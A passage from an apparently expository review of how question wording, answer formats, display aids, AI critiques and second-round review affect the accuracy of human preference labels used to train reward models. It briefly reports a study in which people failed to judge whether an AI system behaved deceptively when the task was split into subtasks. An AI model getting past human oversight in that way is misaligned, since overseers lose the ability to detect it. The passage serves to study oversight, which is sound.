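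The question about outcomes raised matches with partial return by 10 points. This increase is significant by the researchers' test, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors after the same correction for grouped judgements. The question about decision-making had no clear effect. The paper's summary lists it as a small gain in accuracy, but in the detailed results accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. The researchers had to exclude 33 of the 60 people in this experiment. They stopped at nine per group because they couldn't find a tenth qualifying person for the regret group, and the pool of available participants might have changed if they had kept looking.

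The fifth experiment added luck to the game with tunnels that carried the van to a random place on the grid, so a good decision could turn out badly. Regret depends only on the decision, but a related measure, the change in expected return, also depends on where the van happened to end up. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision whether or not it wins, but the change in expected return is higher if it wins.

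The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return. The labels fit that rule slightly better than the control group's labels did, but not significantly. They also fit the regret rule significantly better, which was not intended. The question about decision-making was meant to encourage people to judge by regret, but the share of labels matching the regret rule fell from 66% to 61%. This drop could be due to chance.

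The researchers chose their wordings by voting among themselves and say that others may work better. Designers who reword a question therefore need to test how the new wording affects the labels, because it is hard to predict from the wording alone how people will answer. The results also give little reason to expect that asking "Which answer is more accurate?" would be enough for a hard-to-see property. The participants knew the point values and could see the whole map, while most annotators have less information when they judge a drug dose or an invented citation.

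### Ratings, rankings and marked errors

The answer format can change a label even when the question stays the same. Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared ratings, where people score each output separately, with rankings, where they say which output is better. The two often disagreed about the same outputs.

Ratings and rankings can disagree even when annotators are careful. Someone who gives two answers the same score, say five out of seven, may still pick one when forced to choose. Annotators can also give more weight in a comparison to features that are hard to judge in a single answer, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts. When a rating and a ranking favor different answers, at least one of them fails to reflect the target property for that pair, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To find out, designers would have to check a sample of such pairs against the facts.

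Developers who convert ratings into preference labels also need to decide how far apart two ratings must be to count as a preference. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked participants to rate two chatbot answers on a slider from 1 to 100 and then name a winner or declare a tie. One group read the answers and the other heard them. When participants named a winner, the median gap between their two ratings was 34 points for readers and 20 points for listeners. If a developer treated any gap under 25 points as a tie, more than half of the listeners' stated preferences would be lost, but fewer than half of the readers'.

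Translation researchers use a more detailed format, in which the annotator marks each error in the text. Song and colleagues (2025) compared marking one translation at a time with marking two side by side. Side-by-side marking has made ratings more consistent, as Riley and colleagues noted. If two translations contain the same error, an annotator who sees them on different days may mark it in one and miss it in the other, which makes one translation seem better than the other. An annotator who sees both at once will probably treat the error the same way in each. Whether the ratings also become more valid depends on how often the second text helps the annotator notice the error.

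### The same answers read and heard

Broukhim and colleagues took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two answers, and had a speech program read the answers aloud. The 94 participants they kept each judged 20 exchanges, either as text or as speech, so about nine people rated each answer in each form. Both groups read the earlier part of the conversation as text. The two groups preferred the same answer in 53 of the 100 exchanges, close to the rate expected by chance.

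Some of this disagreement is noise, because two groups of readers would also sometimes disagree. The average ratings in each group were fairly reliable (0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech, where 1 is perfect). If the difference between the two answers in an exchange were equally reliable, and the form (text or speech) made no difference, the groups should agree on the winner in roughly 78% of exchanges. But those figures also reflect differences between exchanges, and the gap between two answers to the same prompt is probably harder to measure, so the expected agreement could be well below 78%. A second group of readers would have provided a better benchmark.

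A separate analysis supports a real effect of using speech rather than text. A statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when the effect of speech could vary between exchanges. Speech did not shift the ratings overall, but it strengthened the preference in some exchanges and weakened it in others. The winner changed between speech and text in 68% of exchanges that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the others.

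Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for text than for speech, a difference that only just reached significance. The researchers suggest that listeners can't skim an answer or see at a glance how long it is. Listeners had to play each recording to the end at least once, whereas readers in the study by de Langis and colleagues often stopped early. Listeners might therefore hear a false claim in the last sentence that many readers would skip. But judging a pair took an average of 136 seconds in speech and 79 in text, and a figure that needs checking is easier to find in text.

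The words were identical in text and audio, so their factual accuracy was too. If accuracy had decided the winners, the form would have mattered only by making errors easier or harder to notice. But participants rated overall quality, and the study has no outside standard for whether readers or listeners judged better. Still, if a developer reuses labels from text to train a voice assistant, many of those labels might have been different if people had listened.

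The study also presented the two answers one after the other, and whichever came second scored about 2.6 points higher in both groups. Showing each answer second in half of the comparisons removes this advantage from the average, but not from individual labels.

### "Can't tell"

If annotators can't see a difference and have no way to say so, they will guess or rely on some other cue. Suppose they can judge 60 of 100 pairs and are right on 90% of those. If they must also label the other 40 and guess at random, 74% of the 100 labels will be right. If they can answer "can't tell" and the designers discard those pairs, 60 labels remain and 90% of them are right.

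Leaving out the pairs where the property was hard to see makes the remaining data look better, but the reward model then learns nothing from those pairs and scores similar outputs by whatever it learned from the easy ones. If longer answers were usually better in the easy pairs, the model will give longer answers higher scores in the hard pairs too. An accuracy test that leaves out the same pairs won't reveal the problem.

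Designers could instead record "can't tell" as a tie, which counts as half a vote for each output. The penalty is then lowest, at 0.69, when the model scores both outputs equally, and it rises to 1.13 if the scores are two points apart. A tie therefore trains the model to give both outputs the same score, which is right for two equally good answers but wrong when one answer gives ten times the proper dose and the annotator doesn't know which. Separate options for "equally good" and "can't compare", as in Christiano and colleagues' robot study, avoid this mistake.

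Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers. In the training experiment, the control group gave 27 of these answers in 500 pairs, while the group trained on regret gave 9 and the group trained on partial return gave 3. A clear rule evidently made people more willing to decide. For some statistical tests, the researchers removed a pair from every group if anyone had answered "can't tell", so those tests cover only pairs that everyone felt able to judge. Removing these pairs probably changed the results little because there were so few such answers, but it could matter a lot for a property that annotators often can't see.

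Cao and colleagues instead asked their volunteers to avoid ties, so that every comparison would yield a label. They showed the robot's return partly to help people decide when the two clips looked equally good. If a volunteer follows the return in such a case, the label reflects the formula used to calculate it and adds no separate human judgement.

A "can't tell" option would be most useful if designers kept those answers and checked whether they cluster by topic. A cluster would show where annotators need more knowledge or a better display.

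### Does steering annotators manufacture the answer?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train people to choose as the algorithm expects. They say they don't try to change what people value, only the rule by which people turn their values into a choice, so that the algorithm can work back from the choice to the values. This is their reply to the objection that designers could seemingly use such training to get any labels they want and still call them human feedback.

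In the driving game, someone trained to judge by partial return picks the clip with the coin, even though the van is driving away from the goal. Her choice means only that this clip earned more points so far, not that she now values coins more than reaching the goal. If the reward model assumes the rule the annotator used, then with enough suitable pairs it can recover the same point values from her choices as from those of someone who judges by regret. But a model that assumes regret would misinterpret her choice and could assign a higher value to coins than to reaching the goal quickly.

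In the experiments with displayed numbers, training and reworded questions, each group's labels fitted its own target rule best. The researchers argue that the changes therefore did more than teach people the point values better, since that alone should have made one group's labels fit both rules best.

The reply is convincing in this game because the researchers fixed the values in advance. They assigned the points, taught them to everyone and tested whether people had learned them. Participants therefore had no values of their own at stake, so the experiments were not a hard test of the reply. After the training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. Many in the partial return group had evidently given labels they would not have chosen themselves.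 This fits the researchers' claim that people can change how they express a preference without changing their own view. It also means that anyone who reads those labels without knowing about the training will be mistaken about what these people think.

Annotators who get no guidance don't produce neutral labels either. The question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to choose a rule, and the reward model is built on one assumed rule, whether or not it is the one they used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought it should have.

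Outside the game, whether designers can legitimately steer annotators depends on what they want from them. If annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, as in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, training them to apply the designers' criterion is what the labelling is for. If annotators are meant to provide evidence about facts, designers can tell them to judge accuracy and ignore length, because this leaves open which answer is accurate. But telling them that answers with more citations are usually accurate supplies part of the conclusion, so the labels would repeat the designers' assumption even where it was false.

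Training annotators to follow a shared rule doesn't work when their labels are supposed to express their own preferences. For example, an annotator might find medical warnings patronising and prefer answers without them. If designers trained her to choose answers with warnings, her labels would agree with everyone else's, but no reward model could recover her objection from them, because the rule she followed ignored it.

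## Which displays and aids bring a hard-to-see property into view?

When better questions and training aren't enough, designers can change the display, as OpenAI did by adding white lines to its robot scene. For text, researchers have tried aids that direct attention to part of an answer, add evidence from a source or point out possible faults. Most of their experiments measure whether people find more errors, and few measure the effect on preference labels or on a model trained on them.

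### One pair of answers, three displays

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether honey will help an eight-month-old baby's cough. Answer A says yes, reports that children in a trial coughed less after honey at bedtime, and suggests half a teaspoon. Answer B says that babies shouldn't have honey before their first birthday because it can contain spores that cause botulism. It suggests fluids instead and says a cough needs a doctor only if it lasts eight weeks. B is right about honey, which matters most here, but eight weeks is far too long to wait with a baby.

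| Display | What it adds | What it can expose | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Only what the annotator already knows | A's dangerous advice, B's eight weeks |
| Citations | For A, a sentence from the trial report saying that honey reduced coughing. For B, a health service's warning about babies and honey | The conflict between A's advice and B's source | The age of the children in A's trial, B's eight weeks (no citation) |
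| Critique | On A, "The trial included no babies." On B, "Pasteurised honey is safe for babies." | A's misuse of the trial | B's eight weeks, the falsehood in the critique of B |

Both quotations are genuine, and A's quotation supports what A says about the trial. A's answer is still misleading because the trial tested older children. The annotator may notice the problem because B's source contradicts A. If both answers had recommended honey and quoted the trial, the annotator would have seen no reason on the screen to doubt the recommendation.

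The critique supplies the missing fact about A, but its objection to B is false because pasteurisation doesn't kill the spores. An annotator who can't tell which comment is right may decide that the answers are equally bad. None of the three displays reveals that B's eight-week advice is wrong. Choosing B is still correct, but the label then rewards everything in B, including that advice.

### Highlighted words and visible sources

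Highlighting is the simplest of these aids. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested an interface for judging five summaries of an article. When an annotator clicked a word, the interface highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries. Six trained annotators judged summaries of 500 articles with this interface and 500 with their old one, with three annotators per article.

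Average agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. But the researchers also changed the task. Annotators had picked the best summary before, and now ranked as many good ones as they wanted. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so some of the drop probably came from unfamiliarity. The researchers couldn't isolate the effect of highlighting, and they didn't measure whether the annotators' choices were right.

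Designers should record how people use an aid instead of asking them whether it helps. All six annotators in the study called the highlighting useful, but one never highlighted a word and another made 509 of the 1,836 highlights. The researchers suspect that people who depend on a team for work may feel obliged to praise its tools.

Highlighting also shows only that words match. It helps annotators quickly spot a name in the summary that isn't in the article. But if a landlord sued a tenant and the summary reverses their roles, highlighting won't reveal the error because every word matches. Annotators who rely on overlap may also favour copied text, as they did in OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project.

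A poor page layout can keep raters from reading evidence that is available to them. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched people rate chatbot answers on pages that put the definitions of the criteria behind a small icon and made raters scroll to reread the source. Most raters struggled to find the instructions and definitions, and some found the definitions only after the experimenter told them where to look. All five people who tested one of the four rating methods complained about scrolling. The team then redesigned the page for that method, fixing the source and the answer in place on the screen and putting the definitions in fold-out text. Raters chose the middle of the scale 33 times on the new page, compared with 59 on the old one, but two of the five still had trouble finding the definitions. With five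 people per version, these results can't show that the ratings became more accurate.

### Quotations from a source

A quotation lets an annotator check a claim without searching for evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that quoted sources to support its answers. Software confirmed that each quotation matched its source word for word. People then judged whether the quotation supported the answer, and their judgements trained a reward model.

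This division of work is sensible because software compares text reliably and a person needs no medical training to see whether a passage supports a sentence about honey. But it tests whether the passage supports the sentence instead of whether the sentence is true. The answers differ when the source is wrong or the passage leaves out a condition. Answer A in the honey example passes both checks.

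A model that selects its own quotations determines part of what the annotator sees, whereas designers choose the camera angle when annotators judge a robot. If annotators reward answers that appear supported, training could make the problem worse by teaching the model to pick passages that look supportive out of context. Designers can reduce this risk by showing the surrounding text or by having a separate system choose the evidence.

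### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested such a separate system at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. People recruited online judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Nine groups each saw a different version of the assistant's output, and a tenth worked without it.

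The main results cover the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about, and it was right about only 60.5% of them. The table shows how often raters were right.

| What raters saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
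| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no aid |
| The same, with a confidence level as well | 84% | Significantly worse than no aid |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the assistant's verdict with its reasoning over-relied on it, following it whether it was right or wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. The selected quotations helped raters when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

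Quotations were also the only aid that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The paper reports unaided accuracy of 69.3%, but its figures for the two groups of sentences imply about 67%, so the gain was four to six points. With nine aids tested, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 19% of the time. Accuracy reached 75.1% in a later run with quotations, which makes a chance result less likely, although some of those raters had more practice by then.

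The researchers add that they counted the assistant as wrong when its final verdict was wrong. Its quotations could still be sound in those cases, which may be why they did no harm. Misleading quotations, like the one from the honey trial, would be a harder test.

### Answers split into claims

A false statement can be hard to spot among the true ones in a long answer. The DxHF interface (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short claims. For example, it splits one sentence about an actor into four claims: he acts, he has written two short films, he has directed two short films, and he is developing his first feature. The interface uses paler grey for claims that seem less relevant to the user's question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The original text stays on the screen.

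In an experiment, 160 people judged five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary display. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Among the 138 people who were less than fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 points. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per pair, which would cost 6 cents at a wage of 12 dollars an hour.

However, the DxHF study measured accuracy as agreement with the original HH-RLHF labels, whose annotators had no such aid and often disagreed with researchers. The result therefore shows that DxHF brought people closer to those annotators' choices, but not that it brought them closer to the facts. The study also excluded questions that needed specialist knowledge and used only ten pairs in total. Splitting an answer into claims doesn't show which claims are true, though it may make each one easier to look up.

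A smaller experiment with 36 people removed one feature at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. Each figure comes from about 108 judgements, so the drop without the links amounts to roughly one judgement.

The shading could also hide errors. The eight-week advice in answer B has little to do with honey, so a program that ranks claims by relevance might fade it. One participant worried more broadly that people who analyse separate claims may not read the whole text. Shi and colleagues accept that their design doesn't suit judgements of coherence, tone or style.

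Splitting a task into subtasks can leave out the question that matters. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into an average of about nine subtasks. People answered the subtasks on which the model was unsure, and the model combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 points on questions that needed a web search. It didn't change on three sets of items about deception, and it fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are based on at most about 30 questions per set, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

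In the deception items, people had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously. These items failed because the program divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never produced a subtask about suspicious behaviour. Better answers to the subtasks couldn't have fixed this.

### Faults marked in the text

Designers can ask annotators to mark the words that are wrong, as the professional translators in Freitag's study did, instead of splitting an answer in advance. An annotator who prefers B overall may have noticed the danger in A or just liked B's tone. If the annotator marks A's "half a teaspoon" and adds the note "unsafe under one year", the note shows that they noticed the danger, and a second person can check it against a health service's website.

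Designers have to weight the marks to turn them into a preference. On the scale from Freitag's study, the honey in answer A and the eight weeks in answer B could each count as one major error. The answers would then tie, even though A's advice could poison the baby. Designers who care about harm would need a wider scale.

Missing information is harder to mark because there are no words to select. A's main fault, for example, is that it omits a warning. Other faults have no single location. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that a complex bug can be spread across many lines of a program, though they did not study such bugs. A form that accepts only marked words would miss both kinds of fault, so annotators also need somewhere to record problems with the answer as a whole.

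### Critiques written by a model

A critique shows the annotator where a fault might be and why it is a fault. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critiques at OpenAI by asking people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long passages. Some people worked unassisted, while others also saw eight critiques from a model. In some summaries, the writer had planted a hard-to-spot fault.

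People found the planted faults 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, and took about as long either way. The average rating of the model's own summaries fell from 5.6 out of 7 without critiques to 4.9 with them. The writers of the misleading summaries checked which of the criticisms were valid, since the critiques might have led people to criticize unfairly. The share of valid criticisms was nearly the same with critiques (71%) as without (73%).

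People shown critiques made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, against 0.62 without them. The share of criticisms that were invalid stayed about the same, which implies that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. People edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Saunders and colleagues first tried a task in which people compared answers but found it more difficult to work with, so their results concern faults in single answers, not preference labels.

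McAleese and colleagues later trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. In one example, a program meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir" checked that the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. The faulty check is visible in the code, but a reader has to think of such a name to notice the flaw.

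The researchers had contractors plant subtle bugs in programs so that they would have known errors to test for. Contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of these bugs than the critic model, CriticGPT. Contractors wrote more thorough reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. These combined reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

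Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. The critics they tested are now old models, so their detection rates are out of date, and current critics may catch more real bugs with fewer false reports.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique on screen, the contractor substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The fourfold difference may overstate how much the critiques helped reviewers find faults, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported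 a problem, and some reviewers may have accepted a false objection.

### People and AI together against AI alone

If an AI system judges better alone than a person does with its help, the case for keeping the person depends on whether people and AI make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority vote 49.9%. Participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

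Someone who always knew which of the two to trust could therefore have reached nearly 78%. Choosing between them by stated confidence reached only 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which could easily be chance. On the deception items, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

Xu and colleagues then showed participants the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by a statistically uncertain 5.3 points on the others. Because participants did no worse on the questions the model got wrong, the result is better evidence that the aid failed to help there than that it caused harm, although the researchers call it over-reliance. Participants did tend to settle on the first suggestion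 even when the second was correct.

Jain and colleagues had more success combining people and AI. Their assistant alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when unaided people took over the 280 sentences it was unsure about, and to 91.3% when people were shown quotations for them. Practice may explain part of that last gain, because earlier participants could return for the round with quotations. In a later round, the assistant and unaided people together reached 90.3% with fewer human ratings per sentence.

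*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar advantage in legal review. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked, but reviewers who used the assistant generally did better than unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes followed its wrong recommendations on cases that unassisted reviewers got right.

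These studies measure accuracy on questions with known answers. An AI system that is more accurate than people on such questions still can't replace them when the label is supposed to express their own preferences.

### Testing an aid on its mistakes

An aid adds evidence, but it also influences which parts of an answer annotators examine. Its average effect can hide the damage this does. Suppose the aid is right on a share p of the pairs, where it raises annotators' accuracy by g points, and wrong on the rest, where it lowers accuracy by l points. Then

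average change = p · g − (1 − p) · l

In Jain's experiment, the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right. The assistant was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so a loss of about 23 points on the rest would have cancelled the gain.

A more accurate aid can do well on average and still cause serious errors. If it is right 95% of the time, and raises labelers' accuracy by 10 points when right but lowers it by 40 when wrong, accuracy rises by 7.5 points overall. But everyone who labels a given pair sees the same hint, so a wrong hint causes systematic errors. A policy trained on these labels could then learn to produce the kind of answer that the aid misjudges. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones that make training worse.

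Designers therefore need to measure the loss separately. A random sample contains too few of the aid's mistakes for this, since an aid that is right 95% of the time would be wrong on only about ten of 200 random pairs. Designers would need about 290 independent judgements with the aid and 290 without it, all on pairs where the aid is wrong, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in annotators' accuracy from 80% to 70%. They could collect the aid's known failures, or write false critiques like the one about pasteurised honey and see how many annotators accept them.

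*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for such failures in ordinary work. For the search service of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, one group of annotators scores answers without help, while another also sees the automated judge's reasoning and citations. Senior experts settle disagreements. A disagreement may mean that the aid exposed an error or misled an annotator, so the experts need evidence beyond what it displays. They also won't see cases where both groups miss the same error.

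Test results can go out of date as annotators improve. Between the first and last rounds of Jain's study, the accuracy of people working alone rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. On sentences the assistant was unsure about, quotations no longer helped these more practised raters, and the version with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence level reduced their odds of being right by about a quarter.

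## What can a second round of annotation fix?

When designers doubt their labels, the simplest second round is independent relabelling, where new annotators don't see the earlier label and the majority decides. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when this helps. Suppose every annotator is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority of 2N + 1 annotators is then right with probability

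q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) · p^(2N + 1 − i) · (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to i = N

Here i is the number of wrong votes, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose who casts them. For three annotators, this gives q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each annotator is right 70% of the time, the majority vote is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote is right 35% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that further.

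Even careful annotators can fall below half when a cue misleads them, for example when false answers tend to be longer than accurate ones.

Real datasets contain both items where annotators can see the target property and items where it is hidden. Suppose, using invented numbers, that annotators can see the property in 80% of items and label 90% of those correctly. In the other 20%, they label 40% correctly.

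| Labels collected | Accuracy, visible items | Accuracy, hidden items | Accuracy overall | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per item | 90% | 40% | 80% | 1 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% | 3 |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% | 5 |
| One per item, then one more on hidden items with a better display | 90% | 75% | 87% | 1.2 |

A majority vote of three annotators raises overall accuracy but lowers accuracy on the hidden items. Overall accuracy here is highest with five annotators. Adding more brings it back towards 80%, because accuracy approaches 100% on the visible items and zero on the hidden ones. Relabelling only the hidden items, with a display that raises accuracy on them to 75%, does better than any vote and costs far less.

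The voting figures assume independent errors. If all three annotators followed the same cue and made the same choices, the vote would still be right on only 80% of items. The last row assumes that designers can find the hidden items. If they find only half, accuracy is 83.5%. They need to find about 69% to match the accuracy of the three-annotator vote, but they would use only 1.14 labels per item instead of three.

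### Choosing which items to relabel

Designers could look for hidden items among those on which annotators disagree. In the illustration, three annotators would split on 72% of the hidden items and 27% of the visible ones, so disagreement would help identify the hidden ones. But if a stronger cue left each annotator right on only 10% of the hidden items, all three would agree on the wrong answer for 73% of them, and disagreement would no longer help.

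Sheng and colleagues tested rules for choosing which items to relabel. They took 12 datasets with known labels, simulated annotators who were right 60% of the time, and trained a classifier on the results. One rule gave new labels to the items whose existing labels were most mixed. This helped at first but eventually did worse than relabelling every item in turn. Most of the new labels went to a few items whose votes stayed mixed, and none went to items whose labels were unanimous but wrong.

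A better rule took into account how many labels an item had. If annotators are right 60% of the time and both answers start out equally likely, three matching votes are right only 77% of the time. Another rule chose items on which a set of trained models was uncertain, regardless of the votes. Classifier accuracy, averaged over the datasets and the course of relabelling, was 73.7% when items were relabelled in turn, 76.4% with the vote-based rule, 78.8% with the model-based rule and 79.5% with the two combined.

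Every item in these experiments had the same chance of a wrong label, so they don't test how the rules handle hidden properties. The researchers expected real annotators to make correlated errors and to find some items harder than others. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers will be confident about a long false answer, so a rule that selects items by the model's uncertainty would skip the labels that need correcting. Designers would need information from outside the labels, such as a topic on which fact-checkers have often found errors.

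Relabelling also uses budget that could go to labelling new items. In one of the datasets, when labels were 60% accurate, relabelling 100 examples improved the classifier more than collecting new ones. With 50 examples and labels that were 80% accurate, collecting new examples helped more.

If the second round brings in someone much better informed, such as an expert who has read the full document, that person's label should replace the earlier ones rather than count as one vote among several. Suppose three annotators are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their majority vote is right 80% of the time, which is worse than the best annotator alone.

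### Translators reviewing marked errors

In review-and-edit, a second annotator edits the first one's work. The fullest study of this method is by Riley and colleagues at Google, presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Professional translators did the annotation using MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the method from Freitag's study that turns marked errors into a score.

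The team used news articles from the 2023 WMT competition: 247 Chinese passages with 16 English translations each, and 100 English passages with 13 German translations each. Three translators first marked every document from scratch. One of them, chosen at random, then reviewed their own marks, while the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also reviewed automatic marks, each from one of two programs. Reviewers could keep, change or delete marks and add new ones, and the team did not tell them where the earlier marks came from.

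The table gives the results as percentages of the number of earlier marks.

| Source of the earlier marks | Languages | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | Chinese to English | 10.9% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 30.1% |
| The same translator | English to German | 10.2% | 6.4% | 83.4% | 41.0% |
| Another translator | Chinese to English | 25.3% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
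| Another translator | English to German | 20.9% | 11.7% | 67.3% | 54.6% |
| A program | Chinese to English | 28.7% | 23.3% | 48.0% | 173.8% |
| A program | English to German | 24.9% | 27.6% | 47.5% | 202.1% |

Reviewers added more marks than they deleted in every condition, even when they were checking their own work. The researchers conclude that the main benefit of a second pass is finding errors that the first pass missed. The figures for programs are high partly because the programs had marked few errors to begin with. Translators working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many. By a rough calculation from these averages, translators who started from a program's marks ended up with about 91% as many marks as a first human pass for Chinese to English, and 103% for English to German. Translators who reviewed human work ended up with more marks than a single human pass in both language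 pairs.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task. Annotators had labelled more than 10,000 texts with attributes of the speaker, such as gender, and an expert later reviewed items on which people and a language model disagreed. The expert upheld over 90% of the annotators' labels for eight of the nine attributes. But for most attributes, the annotators had often missed about half of the labels that the expert thought belonged. Omissions are presumably rarer in the full dataset, because the expert saw only disputed items.

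### Does higher agreement mean better annotations?

Riley's team had no answer key, so it used agreement to test whether review had improved the annotations. It compared sets of marks from people who had not worked on each other's annotations, so shared earlier marks could not inflate the agreement. For example, it compared one translator's review of their own marks with a second translator's review of a third translator's marks.

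When both sides had reviewed, the overlap between the characters they marked, scored from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.306 to 0.359 for Chinese to English and from 0.324 to 0.394 for English to German. The two sides also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, or that they tied. This agreement rose from 53% to 57% for Chinese to English and from 57% to 66% for English to German.

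Some of the rise in overlap could be chance. When people mark more text, their marks overlap more, even if they mark at random. Suppose first-round marks covered 10% of the characters. Two people marking at random would then score 0.10. If the amount they marked grew as much as it did for Chinese to English, they would score about 0.13, an increase of nearly 0.03. The observed gain was 0.05. The true coverage may be lower than 10%, which would make the effect smaller. Random extra marks would also add noise to the translations' scores, so they probably don't explain why the two sides agreed more about which translation was better.

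Even when a second round of annotation really improves agreement, the annotators may all still miss the same errors. Suppose a document contains ten visible errors and five hidden ones. On a first pass, two translators each find six of the visible errors, independently of each other, and on average 60% of each translator's marks match the other's. After reviewing, each finds nine, and the average match rises to 90%. Both sets of marks have improved, but both still miss all five hidden errors. Riley's groups had no members in common, but they had the same profession, instructions and interface, so they could also have missed the same errors.

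The experiment also can't separate the effect of reviewing from the effect of spending more time. No group spent longer on a single pass, and no condition merged two independent sets of marks. Still, omissions were common, and people who had worked separately agreed more after a second look, which is good evidence that review catches missed errors that a translator can see.

### Earlier judgements that reviewers accept

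Reviewers may also accept incorrect error marks. To test this, Riley and colleagues took one document per language pair and added false marks to its translations. They placed each mark on one or two words that none of the three translators had marked, and labelled it a major error of a random type. On average, reviewers left 12.8% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German.

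A few reviewers pushed the averages up. The median reviewer kept 8.8% of the false marks in one language pair and 13.5% in the other, while one English-to-German reviewer kept 78.8%. Designers should therefore look at each reviewer's results as well as the average. The test was fairly easy, since a major error marked on a randomly chosen word often looks absurd. Reviewers would probably keep more false marks if the marks pointed to plausible errors.

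Anchoring means staying too close to an earlier judgement. Survey statisticians saw it decades ago when they checked how clerks had sorted people's answers into categories. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that checkers who could see the category a clerk had chosen missed at least half of the errors. Checkers who can't see it find more errors, but they cost more and make errors of their own.

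The kinds of errors reviewers miss matter as much as the number. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Reviewers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were on the screen.

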